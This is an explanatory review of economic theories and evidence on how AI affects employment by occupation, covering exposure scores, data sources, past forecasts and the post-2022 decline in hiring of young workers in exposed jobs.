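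Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had a language model score about 19,000 O\*NET tasks, partly on how much tacit knowledge they require, and found that better-paid occupations require more of it. This is indirect support at best, because O\*NET describes occupations as a whole, so the scores can't separate a junior accountant's tasks from a senior one's.

Rules that protect a profession may further reduce the jobs open to beginners. Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that requiring a set of tasks to stay in one job can preserve the senior job while eliminating the junior one that used to handle the automated tasks. In the model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), each expert needs a fixed number of routine tasks done and hires one novice for each task that machines can't do. If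 there are ten such tasks and machines take four, the expert hires six novices. Novices become experts by working beside experts, so hiring fewer novices today leaves the economy with fewer skilled people later.

Experiments with AI assistants suggest that employers might instead hire more beginners, if AI lets a beginner do an experienced worker's job for a beginner's pay. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a trial that gave ChatGPT to a random subset of 453 marketers and grant writers. Those given ChatGPT wrote faster and better, and the less skilled writers gained most. But in the review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that some participants in such experiments may hand in the AI's text unchanged, in which case the employer could do without them. The review also finds mixed evidence on who gains most when the work is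 complex.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

How automation affects an occupation also depends on which of its tasks disappear. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a worker must be able to do every task that remains in a job. If machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do can earn more. If machines take over the difficult tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. The paper's main example is two clerical jobs that lost routine tasks to computers. Pay in the table is the average hourly wage, adjusted for inflation.

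| Occupation | Tasks that computers mostly removed | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | The less expert ones, such as basic bookkeeping | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | The more expert ones, such as flagging prices below official support levels | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

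Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, and measured the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised its wording was. Losing expert tasks was associated with lower pay and more workers, while losing inexpert tasks was associated with the opposite. The number of tasks mattered separately, since occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

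Autor and Thompson attribute the decline in bookkeepers to fewer people being qualified for what remained of the job. They assume an elasticity of demand above one, so cheaper bookkeeping would otherwise have created more of it. They acknowledge it is also plausible that businesses already had all the bookkeeping they needed, so higher productivity meant fewer clerks.

If AI takes over expert tasks, such as drafting contracts or reading scans, the theory predicts that those occupations will employ more people at lower pay, so job counts alone would make them look healthy. If AI instead takes over beginners' tasks, as the tacit-knowledge argument implies, occupations should change as bookkeeping did, with fewer workers and higher average pay. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports one early test, a study of job postings in 39 countries. It found that pay rose slightly over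 the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch for jobs whose lower-skill tasks AI could do.

### Desk work before physical work

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that much of what people find easy is hard for machines, and vice versa. Korinek and Suh express this in terms of computing power. A basic computer needs one operation to add two numbers, while a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Vision feels effortless, but it uses a lot of brain tissue and takes a lot of computation to copy. If machines take over the tasks that need the least computation first, they will take over arithmetic early and walking over rough ground late.

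A common explanation is that evolution had far longer to perfect movement than mathematics. Schaal reasons that people should differ little in abilities that evolved long ago and widely in recent ones, so the index also measures how much human performance varies, along with how much training data exists. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed occupations, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. Exposure rose with pay, unlike in job polarisation, where middle-paid jobs shrank. Schaal found no positive relationship between this index and exposure indices that predate language models.

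Schaal's index and the routine-task hypothesis both imply that most cleaners are hard to replace, so the survival of cleaning jobs would not help choose between them. They differ on managers and scientists, whom earlier computers mostly helped.

Physical work may be protected only temporarily. Korinek and Suh thought in 2024 that advances in robotics would probably affect non-routine manual jobs in much the same way as mental ones. But a robot that can clean a hotel room still has to cost less than the cleaner to be worth using. In their study of American growth, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that firms automate next, on average, the tasks with the highest labour costs.

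### When people can move to other tasks

These forces determine which jobs shrink first. What happens to the people who lose those jobs depends on how fast automation proceeds. When it is slower, machines take over some tasks, people move to others, and investment in new machines raises the value of the remaining work.

In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and wages rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year. A version of this could continue even after AGI is invented. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers a world where AI can do every task but computing power is scarce. Employers then automate each group of workers' tasks in order of how much computing they need. While machines take over a task, the group's pay falls and its workers gradually move to the tasks that remain, but total wages rise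 throughout.

Job losses in this regime should be concentrated in a few occupations at a time, while others grow. Many displaced workers find work that uses the same skills, sometimes in the job they already had. Freund and Mann (2025) note in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* that weavers kept working in large numbers after the power loom arrived, but spent their time fixing faults and supervising several looms.

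Freund and Mann estimated Americans' skills from their job histories and simulated what happens when language models take over the processing of information. In the simulation, office workers who chose their jobs because they were good at handling records move to their next-best occupation and take large pay cuts. Colleagues who are better with customers stay and earn more, and people who had avoided these jobs because of the paperwork move in and gain the most. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, although many of the workers who left are worse off. Net employment may not show this turnover, because the same occupation loses some workers and gains others.

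### When machines improve faster than people and investment can adjust

Automation can also happen too fast for the economy to absorb. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which pushes people out of tasks, and investment, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Their simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, enough for machines to supply 82% of all work (4.6 of every 5.6 units). As long as machines are capable of less than 82% of tasks, people are scarce and earn a premium for doing the rest.

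If AI pushes the share of tasks that machines can do above 82% before firms have bought more machines, there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do. Some must compete with machines, which pulls everyone's wage down to what firms pay for a machine to do the same work, roughly a third of the starting wage in the simulations. Wages can collapse while almost a fifth of tasks still require a person. The four scenarios differ mainly in how fast automation proceeds and whether it eventually covers every task.

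| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining human tasks a year, without end | Rise steadily |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks within a few years, then slow progress | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |

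Using the values in their simulations, Korinek and Suh calculate that if hard tasks never run out, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, and eventually collapse when that rate exceeds 18%. These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate of investment, but they suggest that automation could become several times faster and still raise wages.

A collapse in wages need not mean that AGI is close. Korinek and Suh describe a bout of automation in which, for example, AI rapidly automates mental work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages recover once investment catches up, but this takes nine years, a large part of a career.

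In Korinek and Suh's model, workers change tasks instantly and at no cost, so the collapse comes entirely from a shortage of capital. Most theories share this weakness. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that these theories compare the economy before and after a change in technology, and leave out the unemployment, mismatched skills and slow wage adjustment in between. If the theories included these, problems for workers would start at a lower speed of automation.

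Restrepo's second version of the transition assumes plentiful computing power, so employers automate a task as soon as researchers find out how. Employment in that task drops at once. Workers whose skills still have no substitute may earn large premiums until a new method automates their work too. Job losses would follow the order of research breakthroughs, and past losses would be a poor guide to which occupation comes next.

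In the fast regime, displaced workers crowd into a shrinking set of human tasks, so pay should fall in the occupations that take them in, even where AI can do little of the work. Korinek and Suh also model workers who differ in the most complex task they can perform. As automation advances, a dwindling group who can do the most complex tasks earns more and more, while everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Korinek and Suh suggest that some jobs, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, might survive because society insists on people doing them.

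### Which assumptions drive the disagreement

The models make fairly similar predictions about which jobs should shrink first, but differ on which would be left at the end. Which jobs remain depends on whether machines remain unable to do some essential task. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can replicate any human work, including care and physical labour. In his model, all "bottleneck" work, which growth requires, is eventually automated. People may keep "supplementary" work, which the economy can grow without, but their pay never exceeds the cost of having a computer do it. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

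*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes this one assumption so that at least one essential physical task is impossible for machines, and people keep that task even when computing power is unlimited. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is checking what AI produces, so people would move into directing it, verifying its output and accepting liability for mistakes. The last secure jobs would be something like plumbing in the first case and auditing in the second.

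Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it, while wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. The results differ mostly because the models have different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computing power, and people produce everything unaided. Korinek and Suh start with machines already doing 61% of tasks and making workers much more productive. Wages in their model fall to what a person could produce without any machines, which is consistent with Restrepo's guarantee because it doesn't rule out a large fall from modern wages.

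The assumption about weak links determines how soon any of this happens. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between the two camps to this assumption. Jones and Tonetti, who treat weak links as a serious constraint, project output only 4% higher by 2040. They base their model on past automation, which never included a technology that could take over most kinds of mental work at once. If weak links limit output as much as they assume, AI could eliminate a large share of jobs in an occupation such as bookkeeping while total output hardly changed.

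## How are AI exposure and occupational job losses measured?

To test whether AI is shrinking the occupations that theory predicts it will, researchers need a ranking of occupations by how much of their work AI could do, and a count of the people in each occupation over time. Both are estimates, so researchers may put the wrong occupations in the exposed group or mistake a stable occupation for a shrinking one.

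### From a list of tasks to a score

Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, which describes each occupation with about 20 one-sentence tasks. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper's raters judged whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. They labelled the task E1 if the model could do so alone, E2 if it would need extra software built around it, and E0 if it could not.

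The researchers used these labels to calculate three scores for each occupation. The score α is the share of tasks labelled E1, β also counts half of the E2 tasks, and ζ counts all of them. If an occupation has ten tasks, with three labelled E1, four E2 and three E0, then α is 30%, β is 50% and ζ is 70%. The half weight allows for the investment that the extra software requires. This weight is a convention, so there is no more reason to treat 50% as the true figure than 30% or 70%.

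The researchers labelled many tasks with help from people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4 labelled tasks using the same instructions. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1, but the correlation between their labels was only 0.22. Two raters who each label few tasks E1 will agree often, even if they rarely choose the same ones. When the researchers reworded GPT-4's instructions, the correlation between its new and old labels was 0.61.

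*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) criticizes policy research for still relying largely on these scores, which rate the models of early 2023, use an American task list and treat each task separately. Many employment studies, including the ADP payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, use the version of β that GPT-4 produced.

Felten, Raj and Seamans measure exposure using abilities instead of tasks. O\*NET rates how much each occupation relies on 52 abilities, such as written comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Crowd workers judged how closely each ability relates to ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling. An occupation scores highly if the abilities it relies on most are closely related to those applications. The published scores cover 774 occupations and have an average of zero, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. A score of 1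 means an occupation is one standard deviation above the average, and does not show how many of its tasks AI could do. Felten and colleagues later produced a version that counts only language modelling.

The economist Michael Webb measured exposure by extracting verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and counting how often similar pairs appear in an occupation's O\*NET tasks. This method measures what inventors have tried to make AI do, so no one has to judge what AI can do. Webb's scores have almost no correlation with those of Felten or Eloundou (0.03 and −0.03). Studies of "AI-exposed workers" that use different scores may therefore cover quite different people.

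### Scores from actual use

The Anthropic Economic Index measures what people ask Claude to do. Software matches conversations to O\*NET tasks and sorts them by how the person used the model. The index counts a conversation as automation if the person hands over a whole task or only pastes error messages back until the program runs. It counts a conversation as augmentation, meaning that AI assists the worker, if the person develops a draft with Claude, asks it to explain something or has it check their own work. The first release covered only Anthropic's consumer products, and later ones added requests that companies' own software sends to Claude.

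The classification is based only on the conversation, which is the same whether a person who asks for a finished report sends it to a client unread or spends the afternoon rewriting it.

Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor market impacts* (Anthropic, 2026) combines this index with β into a score called observed exposure. A task counts towards the score only if β is at least 0.5 and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use counts in full and assisted use counts half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time its workers spend on each.

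| Occupational group | Share of tasks that a language model could speed up | Share that Claude covers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 33% |
| Computer programmers | – | 75% |
| Data entry keyers | – | 67% |
| Cooks, bartenders, lifeguards | – | 0% |

About 30% of American workers are in occupations with a score of zero. Some of the gap between theoretical exposure and actual use comes from rules and habits. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of people using Claude for it.

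*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between theoretical and observed exposure across 756 occupations. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because a task with a β of zero can't have any observed exposure, which guarantees some of the correlation. For this reason, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that a score combining theoretical exposure with platform data is not independent evidence of adoption.

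Claude's users are not representative of the workforce, and many of them write software. Other companies' records would produce a different ranking of occupations. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* finds that the choice of AI platform behind an exposure measure can change employment estimates by 42 to 93%.

### A score that changes with the technology

Eloundou's scores stay the same from 2023 to 2026, although AI improved a lot over that time. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) therefore rates every occupation at four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents. It dates the last three from when people started to use them widely at work, in March 2023, January 2025 and January 2026.

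Claude Haiku 4.5 first split the 19,281 tasks in O\*NET into 99,157 subtasks and estimated how much of the task's time each one takes. For example, it divided preparing a tax return into gathering the client's documents, computing the tax, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising submission. Claude, GPT-5.6-luna from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google then rated every subtask at every stage in three ways.

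- A is the percentage of the worker's time that AI could save.
- B is the percentage of the task, by time, that AI could complete alone to a professional standard.
- C is the percentage on which a person keeps an advantage, because it needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment.

The task's score is E = [A + B + (100 − C)] / 3. For A and B, the models also had to account for cost, regulation and a typical employer's readiness, which lowered the average agent-stage score from 55 to 44. These are Claude's ratings for the tax return.

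| Stage | A: time saved | B: done alone | C: human advantage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before generative AI | 21.1 | 0 | 80 | 13.7 |
| Chatbots | 37.8 | 0 | 80 | 19.2 |
| Reasoning models | 48.1 | 0 | 20 | 42.7 |
| AI agents | 55.1 | 80 | 20 | 71.7 |

The score rises by 29 points between reasoning models and agents, but the estimated time saving rises by only seven. Nearly all of the score's increase comes from Claude's judgment that an agent can complete the first four subtasks, which take 80% of the time, without a person. Claude had to answer yes or no, so a small improvement in AI can change the score a lot if it changes the answer.

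The researchers averaged the three models' scores for each task, then averaged the task scores in each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that more of its workers report doing. The average occupation scored about 12 before generative AI, 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. The score for computer programmers rose 65 points from the first stage to the last, while the score for dishwashers rose nine.

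The researchers gave the models a description of what AI could do at each stage. It states, among other things, that agents cannot act physically, build trust or replace work that needs a professional licence, so low scores for roofers and cleaners partly reflect this description. If it is wrong, or goes out of date as robots improve, the scores from all three models will be wrong in the same way.

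To test whether the scores were related to actual use, Dominski and colleagues compared them with a survey that asks a representative sample of American workers whether they use generative AI in their jobs. Among the 141 occupations with enough respondents, adoption ranged from 5% to 87%.

| Measure | Correlation with reported adoption |
|---|---|
| Exposure before generative AI | −0.01 |
| Exposure at the agent stage | 0.57 |
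| Change in exposure from before generative AI to agents | 0.71 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 0.73 |
| Felten and colleagues, language modelling | 0.70 |

The change in exposure explains about half of the variation in adoption between occupations, and predicts it better than the level of exposure does. The older, much simpler scores predict adoption equally well, so splitting tasks into subtasks has not improved these predictions. The main benefit of the new method is that its scores are dated, so researchers can check whether employment in an occupation changed when AI became better at its work.

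### When the rater changes

Rating jobs with a language model is cheap. The full set of ratings by Dominski and colleagues cost about $520. But the ratings can depend heavily on which model is used. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave newer models the standard rubric and the same tasks, and the average share of a job's tasks that counted as exposed ranged from 14% to 51%. (Yin's summary for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describes this range as the share of occupations with high exposure, which is a different quantity.) The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists' exposure was 10% when rated by GPT-4, just over 50% by GPT-5 and 80% by Claude.

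These differences affect the results of employment research. Yin and colleagues estimated the effect of exposure on employment in American counties and found it significantly negative with one model's scores but slightly positive and statistically insignificant with another's. They also call the method circular because it uses AI to measure AI's reach.

Dominski and colleagues found much closer agreement. Their three models' task scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.91, and their occupation scores at above 0.9. The study's design made agreement more likely. Every model rated the same subtasks and read the same description of AI's abilities, which was more detailed than what Yin and colleagues' rubric supplies. The researchers also chose the models after testing how well each candidate agreed with Claude. They left a fourth model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, out of the final score. It ranked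 occupations similarly but gave an average score of 27, compared with Claude's 47.

Some comparisons of exposure scores may also look reassuring because they include physical tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how readily AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. With each of three rating models, these ratings correlated with β at 0.91 or higher, but at only 0.38 to 0.43 when physical tasks were left out. Both scores rate office work as more exposed than roofing, but they agree much less on which kinds of office work are most exposed.

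Statements such as "half of all jobs are exposed" therefore have little value unless several models support them. Comparisons between desk work and physical work are more reliable. But a study of whether AI is reaching lawyers before bookkeepers depends on rankings within desk work, where the scores are least reliable.

### The record of earlier forecasts

People often misread AI exposure scores as forecasts of job losses. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* notes that nobody can yet compare current scores with eventual outcomes. Enough time has passed to check older predictions of the same kind.

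The best-known estimate of exposure is Frey and Osborne's from 2013, that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Machine-learning experts labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, and a statistical model extended the labels to 702 occupations using O\*NET ratings of abilities such as originality and finger dexterity. *Behind the headline number* criticises the experts' labels as subjective. It also tests the predictions against American employment from 2013 to 2018, and finds that they add no predictive power to an ordinary measure of how routine an occupation is.

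Handel (2022), writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, examined how unusual such losses would be. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank by at least a quarter per decade, a rate that eliminates 44% of an occupation's jobs in twenty years. Those occupations held 9% of jobs in 1999. This is a harsh standard for Frey and Osborne, who estimated which jobs machines could take over and did not predict that all of them would disappear. It is still a useful baseline for judging AI, because steep declines in single occupations are fairly common but have not recently spread across a large part of the workforce.

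Handel then followed 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had cited as examples of jobs at risk from robots and AI. Their combined employment grew by 7.5% from 2008 to 2018, slightly faster than total employment. The bureau had forecast 7.8% growth for the group, but its forecasts for individual occupations were much less accurate.

| Occupation | Forecast change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
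|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +13% | +9% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |

Employment of translators and customer service representatives grew strongly in a decade when commentators expected these jobs to be among the first lost to automation. A plausible argument that a machine could do a job was therefore a poor guide to whether employers would soon need fewer people to do it. Handel's data end before generative AI, so they don't show that the same occupations are safe now.

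Predictions about offshoring went wrong in a similar way. In the 2000s the economist Alan Blinder used job descriptions to judge which work could move abroad, and concluded that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable. Massenkoff and McCrory note that most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later.

Forecasts based mainly on past employment have done better. Massenkoff found that decades of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' published outlooks correctly predicted whether an occupation would grow or shrink about 70% of the time. The third of occupations with the best outlook grew by 57% over two decades, compared with 12% for the bottom third, according to The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026). However, Anthropic's paper acknowledges that the outlooks added little to a straight-line projection of past employment. Heppner (2025), in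 *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the bureau has underestimated the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. For example, it expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23%, but the number grew by 553%.

Most occupations keep growing or shrinking as they did before, so forecasts that assume this are usually right. Early warning of transformative AI requires predicting when a trend will break, and neither kind of forecast has a good record of doing so. The bureau's projections also provide weak support for observed exposure. Its growth forecast is 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of observed exposure, and has no relationship with β.

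### Counting workers by occupation

No American source is at once fast, large and detailed about occupations.

| Source | Speed | Size | Occupational detail | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | Monthly, within weeks | About 60,000 households | About 470 occupations, with age and education | Too few people in most occupations; no data for October 2025 |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Yearly, almost a year late | About 400,000 workplaces a year | About 800 occupations, with pay but not age | Averages several years; leaves out the self-employed |
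| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Monthly, after about five weeks | About 21,000 workplaces | None, only industry | Cannot show which jobs are open |
| ADP payroll panel | Monthly, within weeks | 3.5 to 5 million workers | Job titles, with age | Not representative; about 30% of titles missing |
| Online job postings | Daily or weekly | Millions of adverts | Job titles and required skills | An advert may not lead to a hire |
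| Résumé and profile data | Monthly | Millions of people | Job titles and career histories | People choose what to report, and when |

The CPS is the only one of these that represents the whole population and also records occupation, age and unemployment every month. It records the last job of people without one, so researchers can calculate unemployment by occupation. But its sample of 60,000 households is roughly one in 2,200, so an occupation with 25,000 workers under 30 would have about a dozen of them in the sample. A chance difference of two or three people would look like a large change in employment.

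Researchers deal with this by combining occupations and months. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that by comparing the most exposed quarter of workers with unexposed workers, they could detect a difference of about one percentage point in how much unemployment rose. That is precise enough to detect a white-collar recession, but not the disappearance of one medium-sized occupation. New graduates who have never had a job also have no last occupation to report, so unemployment figures for young people in exposed occupations leave out many who failed to get into one.

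The federal government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from conducting the Current Population Survey (CPS) in October 2025, and the bureau did not collect the missing data afterwards. The figures that Dominski and colleagues use for the last quarter of 2025 therefore average only November and December. The missing month also interrupts the repeat interviews that researchers use to calculate how many people start new jobs.

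Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, the bureau's annual wage survey, asks employers instead of households, and its sample is large enough to cover small occupations. To get that sample, it combines about three years of responses, which smooths out sudden changes. The bureau also revises its list of occupations periodically, and Handel could follow only 669 of them consistently from 1999 to 2018. Such a source can show declines late. In the bureau's figures, retail sales employment began to fall after 2014, but Heppner notes that census data showed the decline earlier and suggests that limitations of the bureau's surveys may be the reason.

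The monthly survey of job openings records openings, hires, resignations and layoffs. It can show that firms have stopped hiring but are laying off few people. However, it sorts these figures by industry, not occupation, so a bank's advert for a software engineer counts in the same way as its advert for a teller.

### Payroll records and online data

ADP processes payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a subset of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, which is large enough to follow 22-to-25-year-olds in particular occupations. Employers also have little reason to misreport whom they pay. The sample's weaknesses come from which workers and firms it includes.

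The ADP panel covers only full-time workers at firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Firms that opened or closed in that period are missing, so employment in the panel has grown faster than in the country as a whole. If AI lets new companies start with very few junior staff, the panel won't show it. Large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers are overrepresented, shops and restaurants are underrepresented, and the workers are in more AI-exposed occupations than American workers in general. The growing gap between exposed and less exposed young workers is also larger in the ADP panel than in national surveys.

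About 30% of the panel's job titles are missing. Where possible, the researchers fill the gap with the worker's most recent known occupation, or the next known one if there is no earlier record. This assumes that the worker didn't change occupation in between, but such changes are part of what an occupational study tries to measure. They report that their main results are similar with and without the filled-in titles. Estimates that compare workers within the same firm were more sensitive to a recent overhaul of the data.

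Online job postings appear sooner than any official figure and describe the work in detail, but they only measure what employers advertise. An advert can stay up after the firm has lost interest in filling the job, and one advert can cover ten vacancies. Generative AI now also makes adverts so easy to write that employers may post jobs they have less intention of filling. The number of postings could then stay steady while hiring falls, and this would probably be worst among the employers that use AI most.

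Résumé databases, which firms such as Revelio Labs build from online profiles, track individuals from job to job, so they can show whether junior staff are leaving or not being hired. People write their own job titles and may take months to add a new job or remove an old one. Office workers are far more likely to have a profile than cleaners or drivers, so the data are better for comparing graduates with each other than for measuring the country's occupational mix.

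Government records would avoid many of these problems, but the American records that cover nearly every employee generally list the employer's industry, not the worker's occupation. The Nordic countries record both, so their data are among the best for studying how AI affects young workers, though their labour laws and hiring habits differ from American ones.

### Changes inside an occupation

All of these sources count people, adverts or job titles, so they mostly miss changes like the one in secretaries' work between 1977 and 1991. Suppose an accounting firm employs ten accountants who spend 40% of their time entering and checking figures, and AI takes over all of that work. If the firm uses the time to advise more clients, it still employs ten accountants, so employment figures don't change even though AI now does four full-time jobs' worth of work.

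The Current Population Survey (CPS) comes closest to detecting changes in the tasks within a job, because it asks people it interviewed the month before whether their usual duties have changed. A "yes" doesn't show which tasks changed or whether AI was the cause. Job postings can reveal more, because they show which skills employers drop and add, but they cover only advertised jobs.

Official categories can also be too broad. Handel notes that people worried about self-driving lorries often cite a figure of three million drivers, which includes delivery workers who also sell. About 1.7 million drive heavy lorries, and some of those drive cement mixers around town. AI could eliminate long-distance driving jobs while home delivery increased employment in the broader category.

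Changes in job titles can cause the opposite error, making jobs seem lost when they have only been renamed. The number of computer programmers fell 41% between 2008 and 2018 while software employment as a whole grew strongly, and employers had probably started calling some of the missing programmers software developers. If firms now rename junior analysts "AI specialists", analysts will seem to be disappearing and a new occupation will seem to be growing, even if the same people do much the same work.

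Surveys of what people do at work would solve some of these problems. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) bases its scores on tasks that British workers reported in the Skills and Employment Survey, so two people with the same job title can have different exposure. But that survey is run only every few years. Logs from AI companies record tasks almost immediately, but they don't show whether the user is working shorter hours, has taken on other duties or is about to lose their job.

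## Which occupations have lost workers since 2022?

Since late 2022, the overall mix of American jobs has changed at close to its usual speed, but employers have hired far fewer young people for some kinds of office work.

### How fast the mix has changed

Economists often measure the speed of change with the dissimilarity index, which is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to turn one period's job mix into another's. To calculate it, they take each occupation's share of employment at two dates, add up the absolute differences and divide by two:

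D = ½ × Σ |later share − earlier share|

Dividing by two avoids double-counting workers who change occupations, since a clerk who becomes a nurse lowers one occupation's share and raises another's.

| Occupation | Share in 2022 | Share in 2026 | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 40% | 34% | 6 points |
| Nurses | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Programmers | 30% | 31% | 1 point |

The changes add up to 12 points, so the index is half that, 6%. It would also be 6% if nurses had lost six points while clerks gained five and programmers one. The index therefore measures how much the mix has changed, not which occupations shrank.

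*New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, published by Brookings and written by researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, compares changes in the job mix during the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch with those after computers and the internet came into commercial use. The mix changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but the faster pace began before ChatGPT's release, so AI was probably not the main cause. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure barely changed, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs.

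An update in early 2026 gave much the same result. The pace of change had still not risen enough to signal a major shift, and people from highly exposed jobs were staying unemployed for about as long as before (Rogelberg, 2026, *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*). Martha Gimbel, who runs the lab, expects any large effect of AI to appear in both measures. The lab also compared exposed and unexposed occupations and found no relationship between exposure and total employment, even after accounting for other differences between the occupations, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

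These results are good evidence against a large upheaval so far, but weaker evidence against a small one, because the index covers the whole workforce and a change in one age group hardly moves it. The Yale researchers acknowledge that their method might miss a small upheaval.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job displacement in ADP payroll records, which are detailed enough to show changes in smaller groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the panel grew by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

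Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group now has about 890 young workers for every 1,000 it started with. If it had kept pace with the less exposed group, it would have about 1,100, so its employment is about 19% lower than it would have been.

About half of that shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the 19% does not mean that a fifth of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. The shortfall has grown from 15% in July 2025, by the same measure.

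Older workers in exposed occupations have no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%, which is within the range for less exposed ones.

The two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI include customer service representatives, accountants, receptionists, software developers, lawyers and sales managers. Together they accounted for 57% of the panel's 22-to-25-year-old workers in November 2022. The least exposed fifth includes hotel housekeepers, plumbers and forklift drivers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the number of young software developers and customer service workers fell substantially, while the number of young home health aides grew. About 30% of occupations in the most exposed fifth gained young workers, compared with about 60% in the least exposed fifth.

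The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that separation rates among young workers fell after 2022, and that highly exposed occupations saw no smaller a fall than the least exposed ones. If firms had been dismissing young staff and giving their work to AI, separations should have risen in the most exposed occupations. Hiring and separations have both slowed for workers of every age, so people with jobs are staying in them and newcomers find it harder to get hired.

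The decline also varies with how people use AI. Using the Anthropic Economic Index's split between automated and assisted use of Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that each standard-deviation increase in automated use was associated with about 10% lower employment among 22-to-25-year-olds and about 4% lower among 26-to-30-year-olds, with little or no difference among older workers. Assisted use was associated with about 2% higher employment among workers in their forties. One would expect this pattern if AI replaces beginners' knowledge and supports experienced workers' judgment. However, these are correlations, and the index separates the two kinds of use only roughly.

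Base pay has changed much less than employment. It followed similar trends at every age and level of exposure to AI, and starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may be slow to change pay, or that AI may be removing both expert and inexpert tasks, which would push pay in opposite directions. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many of the best-paid exposed jobs.

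Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. The decline was also steeper among young women than young men, because more women work in the exposed occupations that are shrinking.

A change of this kind barely affects the dissimilarity index. The exposed occupations' share of jobs held by 22-to-25-year-olds fell from 57% to about 52%, but that age group held only 7.4% of the panel's jobs, so the shift adds about 0.4 points to an index for workers of all ages. The Yale and ADP findings are therefore compatible.

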